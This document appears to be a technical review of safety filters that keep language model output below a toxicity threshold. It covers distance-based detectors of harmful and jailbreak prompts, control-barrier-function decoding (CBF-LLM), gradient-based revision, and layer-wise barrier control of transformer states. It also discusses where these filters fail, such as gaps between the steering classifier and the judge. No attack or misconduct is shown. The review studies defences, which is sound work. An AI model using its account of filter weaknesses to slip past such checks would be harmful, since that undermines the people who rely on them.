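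Other researchers give practical reasons to use cosine similarity on hidden states anyway. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) cites evidence that training often gives a language model's states a roughly Euclidean structure, and that cosine similarity reflects meaning well in Meta's Llama models. Another measure may work better, though. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) tested an alternative that gives two vectors the highest similarity whenever their entries rank in the same order by size, even if the vectors are not proportional. Across 11 embedding models, it agreed with human judgements of similarity better than cosine similarity did.

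Texts can also be close in meaning but differ in toxicity. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) expresses cosine similarity as a sum of contributions from separate axes, many of which have a recognisable meaning. A complaint about a referee and a threat against a referee could therefore have a high similarity largely because they share a topic.

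### How well distances detect harmful text

Ganguly and colleagues compared Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance on the embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. They measured how far each text was from the average safe text. A random toxic text was farther away than a random safe one 73.3% of the time with Euclidean distance and 94.4% of the time with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 50% expected by chance.

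The same experiment shows why an average can be a poor summary. For standard normal data in 1,024 dimensions, almost every point is about 32 units from the average, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A ball of radius 31 around the average contains about 8% of the points, and a ball of radius 33 contains about 92%. Ganguly and colleagues found that their safe texts also form a hollow shell, so a state close to the average would be unusual.

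Their full detector combines the union of balls with counts of neighbouring examples, and is trained only on safe texts. They tested it on OffensEval and Davidson, two collections of offensive tweets, at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts. It wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of the safe texts, while the best competing method flagged 75.2% and 61.7%. However, the safe texts were requests to chatbots, so the detector may partly have learned to tell tweets from requests.

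The union of balls also has a built-in limit. Ganguly and colleagues prove that if a share α of harmful texts lies outside the range of safe texts, the chance of a harmful text falling inside the union tends to 1 − α as the number of safe examples grows. If α is 0.9, about one harmful text in ten will pass this test as safe, even with a very large number of safe examples.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested the distance method on eight sets of prompts, using hidden states from several chatbots. They measured the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful prompts and raises few false alarms. The method's average score was between 85.95 and 90.18 out of 100, depending on the chatbot. WildGuard, the best of the separate language models trained to judge prompts, scored 88.93. The distance method did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, scoring between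 64.40 and 76.51.

*Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) reports that, in the last block of a model, the average correlation distance was 0.333 between normal and jailbreak prompts and 0.167 among normal prompts. Correlation distance is 1 minus the cosine of two vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. These averages show that the groups differ, but they do not give the error rate at any threshold.

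All these figures concern recognising existing texts. A filter also has to change states, which brings in distance in other ways.

### Three uses of distance

A filter can use distance to define the unsafe region, to measure how far a state is from the region's boundary, or to measure the size of a correction. It can use a different measure for each purpose. For example, the filter of Tran and colleagues defines the region with a trained classifier, without any distance, but uses Euclidean distance to choose the smallest correction.

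Singh and colleagues define their margin as the threshold minus the toxicity score, so it is in units of the score, although they describe it as a positive distance from the boundary. In the earlier example with s(x) = x² / (1 + x²) and a boundary at −2 and 2, the margin is 0.3 at x = 1, where the distance to the boundary is 1, and 0.8 at x = 0, where the distance is 2.

Rescaling the score changes the margin without moving the boundary. The table compares the original constraint function, the same function multiplied by 10, and a version based on the log-odds ln(s / (1 − s)), which in this example equal ln x².

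| Constraint function | Boundary | Margin at x = 1 | States with a margin of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 − s(x) | −2 and 2 | 0.3 | −1 to 1 |
| 10 × (0.8 − s(x)) | −2 and 2 | 3 | −1.83 to 1.83 |
| ln 4 − ln x² | −2 and 2 | 1.39 | −1.72 to 1.72 |

All three functions define the same safe set, but a required margin of 0.3 is much stricter for the first than for the others. A margin guarantees a minimum distance from the boundary only if the score's slope has a known upper bound. If the slope never exceeds L, a state with margin m is at least m / L from the boundary. Here the steepest slope is about 0.65, so a margin of 0.3 guarantees a distance of at least 0.46. The actual distance is more than twice that.

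TrajGuard, by contrast, measures an actual distance. For each layer, it computes the smallest change that would move a jailbreak's state out of the malicious ellipsoid, then takes the median over many jailbreaks.

The choice of distance determines where a filter moves an unsafe state. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier filter, SaP, that looks for the allowed state x* with the smallest ‖x − x*‖ from the original state x. Suppose a state is unsafe when its two coordinates add up to more than 1, and the model produces (1, 1). The closest safe state by Euclidean distance is (0.5, 0.5). By Mahalanobis distance, with variances of 1 and 0.01, it is about (0.01, 0.99), because this distance gives far more weight to changes in the second coordinate. Both corrections reach the same boundary, but the Mahalanobis correction moves the state almost entirely in a direction where states normally vary.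 That may disturb the text less, though this example cannot show that it does.

### The embedding gap

Even a well-chosen distance describes a region of vectors, but the filter has to control sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. The gap is that most vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and that some may come from sentences with a different meaning.

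Researchers studied small classifiers that recognise either medical questions or questions such as "Are you a robot?". They drew a box around each known question in a 30-dimensional embedding space, then used a verification program to try to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. To see whether the boxes were useful, they generated altered versions of the questions, with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and counted how many fell inside a box.

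| Box around each question | Boxes proved (robot / medical) | Altered questions inside (robot / medical) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with sides of 0.01 | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube with sides of 0.1 | 0% / 5% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box fitted around altered versions | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

The smallest cubes were easy to verify but contained almost nothing except the original questions. For medical questions, only 10 of 11,209 altered versions fell inside. Larger cubes contained many more, but most of the proofs failed. Boxes fitted around altered versions did better than cubes of a similar volume. After the researchers trained the classifiers on such boxes and switched to a more precise program, they verified 45.12% of the boxes for robot questions and 82.24% for medical ones.

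A toxic region made of small balls would probably have the same weakness. It would contain the known insults and few of their variations.

The other part of the gap, boxes that contained a sentence from the wrong class, was rarer, affecting at most 0.09% of the boxes (3 out of 3,400). One such sentence, "You a chump", fell in a box meant for questions about being a robot. Casadio and colleagues trace some of the errors to doubtful labels in the data. The low rate also depends on the size of the boxes, since the verified ones in that experiment held only about a fifth of the altered robot questions.

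Fitting a region around reworded examples is risky because rewording can change their meaning. When a language model rephrased the robot-question data, one human judge found that the original label no longer applied to 20% of a sample of 50, and a second judge put the figure at 24%.

### Hard cases for any distance

Toxicity can depend on a single word, on punctuation or on who is speaking. Four invented sentences show the difficulty:

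| Case | Sentence | Contains a word used as an insult? | Hostile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "You are not an idiot." | Yes | No |
| Quotation | "He shouted 'you idiot' at the referee and was sent off." | Yes | No |
| Reclaimed slur | "I'm queer and proud of it." | Yes | No |
| Polite hostility | "How brave of you to speak on a subject you know so little about." | No | Yes |

Casadio and colleagues provide some evidence on negation. They made 17,340 small edits to robot questions using six methods, including negating a verb. With their smallest embedding model, all but 131 edited questions kept a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original. If each method supplied a sixth of the edits, at least 95% of the negated questions stayed above 0.6.

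For those questions the closeness is harmless, because "Are you not a robot?" means the same as "Are you a robot?". The same closeness between "You are an idiot" and "You are not an idiot" would be a serious error. The result also varies with the data, since only about one in eight edits to the other sentences in the dataset stayed above 0.6.

When a report quotes an insult, the surrounding text makes it harmless. A language model's states can reflect that context, but a feature that averages those states over all tokens may still be close to that of a real insult if the quoted words make up most of the text. The context may also be missing while the model is writing, because the words that condemn a quotation may come only after it.

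The text may not contain enough information to tell whether a reclaimed slur is toxic. "Typical queer behaviour" can be a joke between friends or an insult from a stranger. If the prompt and the answer are identical in both situations, the model computes identical states, so no choice of feature or distance can separate the joke from the insult.

A ball around the average toxic state can miss both open and polite insults. Suppose open insults have states around (2, 0) and polite ones around (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), which is 1.41 away from both, so a ball of radius 1.1 around it contains neither. Separate balls around the two groups would cover both. If the non-toxic average is (0, 0), the mean-difference rule also covers both, because it flags every state whose coordinates add up to more than 1. But it would also flag (10, 10), which is far from every example of either kind.

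## Constraining the text as it is decoded

A filter can avoid having to choose a feature and a distance by treating the text itself as the state. A text classifier then supplies the constraint function h, and the filter acts only on the choice of the next token. Miyaoka and Inoue built such a system, CBF-LLM. CBF stands for control barrier function, a constraint function that a controller can always keep from falling too fast.

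### The barrier condition for text

Let h(now) be the value for the text so far and h(next) the value after one more token. The filter allows a token only if

h(next) ≥ γ · h(now)

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose that h(now) is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. The next text must then have a value of at least 0.4, and if it falls that far, the one after must have at least 0.2. After k tokens, h is at least γᵏ times its starting value, so a text that starts in the safe set stays there. The permitted drop is (1 − γ) · h(now), which shrinks as the text approaches the boundary. Control engineers often state the same condition for continuous time, as a limit on the rate at which h falls.

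With γ = 0, the filter rejects only tokens that would take the text out of the safe set. With γ = 1, it rejects any token that would lower h. By Miyaoka and Inoue's own inequality, the plain blocklist is therefore γ = 0, although they describe γ = 1 as equivalent to a blocklist. An earlier version of the work, *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), uses α = 1 − γ and correctly assigns the blocklist to α = 1. The error matters because the barrier condition is only worth using if it works better than a blocklist.

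To choose a token, the filter goes through the vocabulary from the most probable token downwards, appends each candidate to the text and scores the result. It stops when it has found a set number of allowed tokens, 30 in the experiments. It gives every other token a probability of zero, divides the remaining probabilities by their sum and draws from them. Here is an invented case with four candidates and h(now) = 0.6:

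| Candidate | Original probability | h(next) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Candidate C is the most probable and leads to a safe text, but γ = 0.5 excludes it because h would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The aim is to block tokens that "give the conversation a dubious tone" before the text becomes undesirable.

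Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this procedure changes the model's probabilities as little as the condition permits. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new probabilities Q and the original ones P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t) ln(Q(t) / P(t))

Every disallowed token must have Q(t) = 0. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the allowed tokens' probabilities summing to 1, shows that Q(t)/P(t) must be the same for every allowed token. Q(t) must therefore equal P(t)/Z for these tokens, where Z is their total original probability. The divergence is then −ln Z, which in the example is 0.11 for γ = 0, 0.69 for γ = 0.5 and 1.61 for γ = 1.

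The proof covers one token at a time. Making the smallest change at each token need not produce the smallest change to the whole text, because the filter does not account for what is likely to follow each allowed token.

### The experiment with positive text

In the experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue tried to generate positive text, so the results provide little direct evidence about toxicity. They used Llama 3 8B as the language model and a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa. The classifier gives a text separate scores for negative, neutral and positive, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two.

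The researchers took the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts as openings. They used only openings that the classifier rated as positive but that the unfiltered model had continued into non-positive text, so that a filter would have something to correct. The model then generated up to 30 more tokens for each opening. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated the results for naturalness and positiveness, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

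| Setting | Naturalness | Positiveness | Rejected tokens per text | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 0.358 | 0.368 | 368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 299 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 469 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 335 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 575 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 0.324 | 0.660 | about 10,500 | 0.548 |

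The blocklist alone raised positiveness from 0.242 to 0.368. Values of γ between 0.2 and 0.8 changed it little in either direction, and with only 50 openings such small differences could be due to chance. Only γ = 1 had a large further effect, but generation then took almost five times as long as with no filter. It also produced odd text, such as a continuation of "I agree with you on" that ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa", probably because few ordinary words could raise an already high score.

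The 2024 version gives stronger evidence for the barrier condition. It generated 100 texts from a single opening, "Everyone says you will be a good researcher in the future, but". The blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, compared with 138 for γ = 0.2 and 162 for γ = 0.7. A stricter rule can reject fewer tokens because it keeps the text away from the boundary of the safe set. With the blocklist, the text often drifted to values of h near zero, where many possible next tokens would take it out of the safe set. The advantage was inconsistent in the later experiment, where γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 rejected fewer tokens than the blocklist but γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8 rejected more.

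### What the guarantee needs

Filtering the text directly simplifies much of the safety argument. The state is the text itself, so there is no need to predict the text from a hidden state. Every token the model can draw satisfies the condition, so random sampling cannot violate it. The classifier can also be discontinuous, because the filter tests each candidate separately and needs no gradient. However, the filter requires many classifier runs, about 40 per generated token for the blocklist in the 50-opening experiment.

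The guarantee holds only if the text starts in the safe set. Suppose that a toxic prompt gives h = −0.5. With γ = 0.8, the next value must be at least −0.4, and after ten tokens at least −0.05, but the condition never forces h to reach zero. With γ = 1, the strictest setting inside the safe set but the most lenient outside it, the text may stay at −0.5 indefinitely. Only γ = 0 requires the text to return to the safe set immediately. The experiment avoided this problem by using openings that the classifier already rated as positive, but a chatbot cannot choose its prompts.

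Decoding also requires at least one allowed token at every step. The published procedure searches until it finds 30 allowed tokens, and it has no rule for when the vocabulary contains fewer. Miyaoka and Inoue suggest that developers could later add a second filter, such as one that keeps text readable for children, without changing the first. Tokens would then have to pass both filters, so a step would be more likely to have no allowed tokens.

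The hardest requirement is that the classifier must score fragments, although it was trained on whole texts. Miyaoka and Inoue point out that it may rate "It is a nice day." accurately but "It is a" unreliably. To illustrate the harm this can do, they use the sentence "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!". The sentence as a whole is encouraging, but a filter that checks each token would probably stop it at "clumsy".

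Wrongly passing a fragment is less damaging in principle than wrongly rejecting one, because the filter still checks the finished text. In these experiments, however, generation stopped after 30 tokens, often mid-sentence, so even the last check could be on a fragment.

A correct check of h also proves only how the classifier rates the text. In the 2024 experiment, one text that passed the blocklist contained the words "your work is too tiny". The classifier must have rated it as positive, and Miyaoka and Inoue count it among the positive results, though few readers would consider it positive.

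### Checking several tokens at once

Miyaoka and Inoue also tested a version that looks several tokens ahead, to reject fewer promising fragments. The language model writes three-token blocks, and the filter keeps only those after which the barrier condition holds. Once it has kept K blocks, it picks one at random, weighted by the language model's probability for each. The comparison method, blockwise best-of-K, writes K blocks and takes the one with the best score, even if that score is bad.

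| K | Method | Non-positive texts | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Barrier filter, γ = 0.2 | 0% | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Best-of-K | 30% | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | Barrier filter, γ = 0.2 | 0% | 0.718 | 0.333 |
| 4 | Best-of-K | 2% | 0.695 | 0.655 |
| 5 | Barrier filter, γ = 0.2 | 0% | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Best-of-K | 0% | 0.701 | 1.05 |

The filter's clearest advantage is at K = 2, where best-of-K often has no good block to choose from. By K = 5 both methods produced only positive texts, though the filter was still more than twice as fast. The naturalness scores are hard to interpret because they are about twice as high as in the first experiment, and well above the unfiltered model's 0.375, even though the model, classifier and openings were the same.

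Three tokens are also too few for the "clumsy" sentence. After "You are", the block would end at "but" or earlier, and the praise comes only at the seventh token. Longer blocks would help, but the model would have to write and discard more text to find enough blocks that pass. Some later methods instead train a function to predict where a partial text is heading.

### Revising the whole text

Another solution is to give the classifier a complete draft. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, did this before barrier conditions came into use for text. Their method, MuCoLa, fixes the length of the continuation in advance and fills every position with the input vector of a random token. It then revises all positions together, up to 250 times, to lower the quantity

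E(y) = −log P(y) + λ (p(y) − ε)

Here P(y) is the probability the language model assigns to the draft y, p(y) is the classifier's toxicity probability and ε is the threshold, set to 0.01. The weight λ grows while the draft is too toxic and shrinks towards zero once it satisfies the constraint, which leaves only the term for P(y). Each revision follows the gradient of E, adds random noise so that different runs give different texts, and replaces every vector with that of the nearest real token. Without that last step, most of the solutions were garbled text.

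Kumar and colleagues tested MuCoLa with GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. Perspective scored the results for toxicity, while a separate RoBERTa classifier steered the decoding. MuCoLa reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 52.0% to 8.8%. DExperts, an earlier method that adjusts token probabilities with two extra language models, reduced it to 11.8%. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. It rose from 25.5 to 29.9 with MuCoLa and to 38.2 with DExperts.

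880 prompts still led to a toxic continuation by Perspective's standard, even though the steering threshold was only 0.01. This may be partly because the two classifiers disagree, since the steering classifier was right on only about 93% of held-out comments. MuCoLa also does not always enforce its constraint. If the search fails repeatedly, it returns an ordinary continuation from the language model, even if that continuation is toxic. MuCoLa is also 15 to 20 times slower than writing token by token. When its constraints conflicted, as in a request for a positive text containing a typically negative word or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time.

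### Weighting tokens by where they lead

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, keep writing from left to right but score each token by the whole texts that could follow it. Let A be the event that the finished text satisfies the constraint. The correct probability of the next token t after the text s is then

P(t | s, A) = P(t | s) · P(A | s ⊕ t) / P(A | s)

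Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 90% of the texts that follow the first are acceptable, compared with 10% of those that follow the second. If both fragments pass the classifier, CBF-LLM leaves the probabilities at 0.5 each. The formula instead changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. Under the formula, "clumsy" would keep some probability, depending on how often such sentences end kindly.

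An exact calculation of P(A | s ⊕ t) would have to cover every possible ending. The method, SConE, estimates it from one quick draft per candidate token. A small auxiliary model completes the text, the classifier scores the draft, and SConE uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the average score over similar drafts. The estimate only changes how likely each token is to be chosen, so it cannot guarantee that a toxic text never appears.

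Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE with Llama 3.2 1B on 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts, with ten continuations per prompt. Without control, 37.25% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Best-of-N, which generates several complete texts and keeps the one with the best score, reduced this to 2.75%, and SConE reduced it to 0.25%, or one prompt in 400. Perplexity rose from 12.2 to 14.9 with SConE and to 15.5 with best-of-N.

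The same RoBERTa classifier steered the text and scored its toxicity. Ahmed and colleagues defend this by treating the classifier as the ground truth for the property they want to control. On that view, the result shows that text generated with SConE meets the classifier's criterion very well. The experiment did not test whether people would find the texts less toxic.

### Constrained diffusion models

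A common type of diffusion language model starts with every position masked and fills the positions in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. At each step it keeps a probability distribution over tokens for every position, so a classifier can score a draft of the whole text.

Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, correct the draft after each step. If P stands for the model's current distributions, g for the toxicity score and τ for the threshold, they look for the Q that minimises

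KL(P‖Q) subject to g(argmax Q) ≤ τ

where argmax Q is the text made of the most probable token at each position. This reverses the order of P and Q in the CBF-LLM formula, which has a practical effect. The divergence becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows, so the method cannot simply ban tokens. It lowers the probability of the offending ones until others overtake them. The constraint applies only to the most probable tokens, so it assumes greedy decoding.

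To find Q, the method adds a penalty for exceeding τ and increases the penalty's weight until the text passes. Choosing the most probable token gives no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation instead. There is no general proof that the search succeeds. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees success for convex constraint sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. There is no reason to expect the texts that a neural classifier accepts to form such a set.

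Cardei and colleagues generated 1,000 texts of 100 tokens from toxic prompts, using a diffusion model with 110 million parameters. Without the constraint, 32.1% of the texts scored above 0.25 for toxicity, 23.2% above 0.5 and 17.2% above 0.75. When the constraint was set at any of these thresholds, no text exceeded it. PPLM, an older method that steers GPT-2 with a classifier's gradients, left 8.4% of texts above 0.5.

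The constraint reduced fluency moderately, but the text was already poor without it. Mean perplexity rose from 46.7 to between 54.9 and 61.6, with the largest rise at the strictest threshold. A language model rated coherence at 20.0 out of 100 without the constraint and between 20.2 and 20.9 with it, compared with 57.1 for unconstrained Llama 3.2 1B.

The violation rates again come from the classifier that steered the text, a version of the language model GPT-Neo that the researchers had trained on Jigsaw's comments. Christopher and colleagues, who report almost the same results, acknowledge that they assess the constraint by this learned score. Since the search continues until the classifier accepts the text, a rate of zero mainly shows that the search finished. Cardei and colleagues ran a stronger test in an experiment on molecules, where they steered with one scorer and judged with a separate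 one.

### Which classifier did the judging

| Method | Judge | Toxic results without / with the method | Perplexity without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | Perspective, not used for steering | 52.0% / 8.8% of prompts | 25.5 / 29.9 |
| SConE | The steering classifier | 37.25% / 0.25% of prompts | 12.2 / 14.9 |
| Constrained diffusion, τ = 0.5 | The steering classifier | 23.2% / 0% of texts | 46.7 / 59.4 |

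The methods cannot be ranked by these figures, because the prompts, models and measures differ. A prompt counts as toxic for MuCoLa if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, and for SConE if any of its ten is. Perplexity can also mislead. In the SConE experiment, a standard search for highly probable text had the lowest perplexity, 8.0, because its output was repetitive.

The choice of judge can still account for part of the gap. In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues used MuCoLa to write positive text and had several classifiers judge it. When they steered with a classifier trained on film reviews, another film-review classifier rated 84.6% of the texts as positive, but one trained on Yelp reviews of businesses rated only 77.5% positive. Steering with both kinds of classifier at once raised these figures to 93.7% and 91.0%. A third judge, trained on 15 datasets, rated 88.0% of the texts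 as positive when the film-review classifier steered alone and 96.0% when both kinds were used.

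## Keeping the last token's state inside the set across layers

CBF-LLM lets the model finish its computation and then rejects tokens. Silvestre and colleagues intervene earlier, while the last token's vector is passing through the layers. They use the last-token region, with the constraint function h(y) = γ − h0(y_k), where γ is again the toxicity threshold. Their paper is a proof about a mathematical model of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Singh and colleagues later derived a formula for the correction from this idea and simulated it on a very small example.

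### Depth as time

In most modern networks, a layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

x(l + 1) = x(l) + τ F(x(l))

Here l is the layer number, F is what the layer computes and τ is a step size. Euler's method for solving the differential equation dx/dt = F(x) uses the same formula. It takes a short straight step in the current direction, works out the new direction, and takes another step. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain how this lets engineers study the differential equation instead of the layers, treating a token's vector as a moving point and depth as time.

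Silvestre and colleagues assume that each layer ends by rescaling every vector y so that yᵀWy = 1, where W is a fixed matrix. The vectors that satisfy this equation form an ellipsoid, which is a sphere of radius 1 if W is the identity matrix. Attention and the feed-forward network together set each token's velocity on this surface.

A controller sets the velocity of only the first token, through an input u. This token influences the others through attention. Silvestre and colleagues compare this to prefixing, which puts extra text in front of a prompt to steer the model away from toxicity. In their version, the prefix is a single vector that changes from layer to layer, and the rest of the model stays the same.

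### The barrier condition in continuous time

In continuous time, the barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(h) = h, a margin of 0.4 may shrink at a rate of at most 0.4, and a margin of 0.1 at a rate of at most 0.1. The margin is then always at least h(0)e⁻ᵗ, so it never reaches zero.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a trajectory cannot leave the safe set if h never decreases on the boundary. Some later methods required h never to decrease anywhere, which is safe but forbids harmless movements far from the boundary. The barrier condition allows those movements. It also applies outside the safe set, where α(h) is negative, so h has to rise and the system returns to the set after a small disturbance.

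Nagumo's theorem is one reason h needs a nonzero gradient on the boundary. For example, the safe set of h(x) = x³ is x ≥ 0. The slope of h is zero at x = 0, so dh/dt is zero there however x moves. A state moving steadily left would therefore pass the boundary test and still leave the safe set.

### The second-order condition

The controller cannot enforce this condition directly. The constraint function depends only on the last token, whose velocity depends on the first token's position, not its velocity, so the input u does not appear in dh/dt. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that in such cases the system's natural dynamics alone determine whether the condition holds. Similarly, braking changes a car's speed only gradually and its distance from a wall more gradually still.

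The remedy is to apply the barrier condition again. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, developed a general form that can be repeated until the input appears. Silvestre and colleagues need only two rounds. They define

h1 = dh/dt + α(h)

which is zero or positive exactly when the first condition holds, and then require

dh1/dt ≥ −α1(h1)

where α1 is another increasing function with α1(0) = 0. Moving the first token changes the last token's velocity, so u does appear here.

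Suppose that α(h) = h and α1(h1) = h1, and that the controller does only the minimum that the second condition requires. Two trajectories start with a margin of 0.4 but different rates of change:

| Starting dh/dt | Starting h1 | Margin at time t | At t = 2 | At t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.1 | (0.4 + 0.1t)e⁻ᵗ | 0.081 | 0.006 |
| −0.5 | −0.1 | (0.4 − 0.1t)e⁻ᵗ | 0.027 | −0.0007 |

The second trajectory starts in the safe set but leaves it because it approaches the boundary too fast. The guarantee therefore covers only trajectories that start with h and h1 both nonnegative.

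### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of Silvestre and colleagues is that, under two assumptions, every state in a region around the set where h and h1 are both nonnegative has an input u that satisfies the second-order condition. A trajectory that starts in that set and always uses such inputs keeps its toxicity score at or below γ.

The first assumption is that the classifier's gradient may be zero only in the interior of the set. A zero gradient is acceptable there because the proof uses an α1 steep enough for the condition to hold at such points without any control.

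The second assumption is that the controller can produce any small change in the last token's velocity by moving the first token. Silvestre and colleagues calculate the matrix that converts movements of the first token into changes in the last token's velocity. The assumption holds when the determinant of this matrix is nonzero. The determinant is a real-analytic function of the attention parameters, and they find one choice of parameters for which it is nonzero. Therefore, at any given state and layer, it is nonzero for "almost every choice of parameters", meaning that the exceptions form a set with zero volume.

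The result does not show that one model has this influence at every state. Suppose the influence is p − y, where the parameter p and the state y are between 0 and 1. At any given state y, the influence is zero only when p = y, so almost every parameter works there, but every parameter fails at the state y = p. Silvestre and colleagues overlook this difference in their final corollary, which states the result for almost every choice of parameters on the whole region. Singh and colleagues point out that the exceptional parameters may differ from state to state, so a trained model needs its own check.

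No model of this kind can satisfy the second assumption on the whole set. With the other tokens fixed, the push on the last token depends on the first token's position on a closed surface. The push towards safety is strongest at some position on that surface. A small movement from there does not change the strength of the push to first order, so the influence in that direction is zero. This position also gives the largest possible h1, so it belongs to the set whenever any position of the first token does.

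The limit has practical consequences. Suppose that there are two tokens on a circle, the first at angle φ and the last at angle θ, and that

dθ/dt = 0.5 sin(φ − θ) + 0.7

The first term is attention, which pulls the last token towards the first, and the second is the feed-forward network. Attention can slow the last token by at most 0.5, so θ grows at a rate of at least 0.2 whatever the controller does. If the unsafe region begins at 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians, a token that starts at 0 degrees enters it within 5.2 units of time. The determinant is still 0.25 at every state. However, it also includes movements of the first token off the circle, which the rescaling makes impossible, so a nonzero determinant does not prove that the controller has enough influence.

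The theorem can therefore be useful only on a smaller region without such positions, and its guarantee would end when the trajectory left that region. Singh and colleagues include this restriction in their theorem, although they too propose the determinant as the check.

Silvestre and colleagues leave designing the controller to others and report no experiment. They expect the extra computation to be modest, because the second-order condition is linear in u.

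### Enforcing a margin

The first trajectory in the earlier table never leaves the safe set, but at t = 5 its margin is only 0.006. A small error in the model or the classifier could be enough to make it unsafe. Singh and colleagues therefore require h to stay above a fixed margin ε, using a barrier Lyapunov function. One of their two versions is

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

V grows without limit as h falls towards ε, so h cannot reach ε as long as V stays finite. The filter cannot push V all the way down to zero, because the toxicity score is never negative and h can therefore never exceed γ. Instead, Singh and colleagues choose a target margin h_c between ε and γ and require

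dV/dt ≤ −β (V(h) − V(h_c))

where β sets the speed of recovery. This amounts to a minimum rate of change for h. With the values from their simulation, ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, the minimum is:

| Margin h | V(h) | Minimum dh/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.28 |

Below the target, the margin has to grow, whereas the ordinary barrier condition lets it shrink at any positive value. A trajectory that starts at 0.12 has a margin of at least 0.22 after one unit of time. Singh and colleagues prove that, while the trajectory stays in the region where their assumptions hold,

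h(t) ≥ min(h(0), h_c)

With this clearance floor, a trajectory that starts at 0.2 never falls below 0.2, and one that starts at 0.45 never falls below 0.3.

The floor applies only if h is already changing at the minimum rate or faster when the pass begins. If the margin starts at 0.2, it must already be growing at a rate of about 0.12. A program can check this before generation, but Singh and colleagues offer no method for prompts that fail it.

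To maintain the minimum rate, the filter places a lower bound b on dh1/dt. Let c be the value of dh1/dt under the planned input u_nom, and let a be the vector that describes how each component of u changes it. The smallest sufficient correction gives

u* = u_nom + max(0, (b − c) / ‖a‖²) a

If c is at least b, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it pushes along a, the most effective direction, just far enough to make up the shortfall. For example, if c falls short of b by 0.2 and a = (0.3, 0.4), the correction is (0.24, 0.32), which raises dh1/dt by exactly 0.2. Ames and colleagues give the same kind of minimal correction for the ordinary barrier condition. Singh and colleagues estimate the computation per step as a small multiple of that needed for the tokens' velocities.

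### The two-token simulation

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with one attention head and two tokens that move on a circle. Their toxicity score, 1 − y·y*, equals 1 − cos θ from the earlier example, where θ is the angle between the last token's vector y and the safe direction y*. With a threshold of 0.5, the margin is cos θ − 0.5. The planned input was zero, and all 150 starting states met the condition on the initial rate.

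| Quantity | Margin h | Angle from the safe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 60° |
| Required margin ε | 0.1 | 53.1° |
| Target margin h_c | 0.3 | 36.9° |
| Median closest approach, ordinary barrier filter | 0.080 | 54.5° |
| Median closest approach, margin filter | 0.340 | 32.9° |

No trajectory crossed the threshold with either filter. With the margin filter, however, 2 of the 150 trials (1.3%) breached the required margin, which the theorem rules out in continuous time. Singh and colleagues think the simulation's time steps are a plausible cause, because the bound b changes very quickly near ε, but they did not test this by repeating the simulation with smaller steps.

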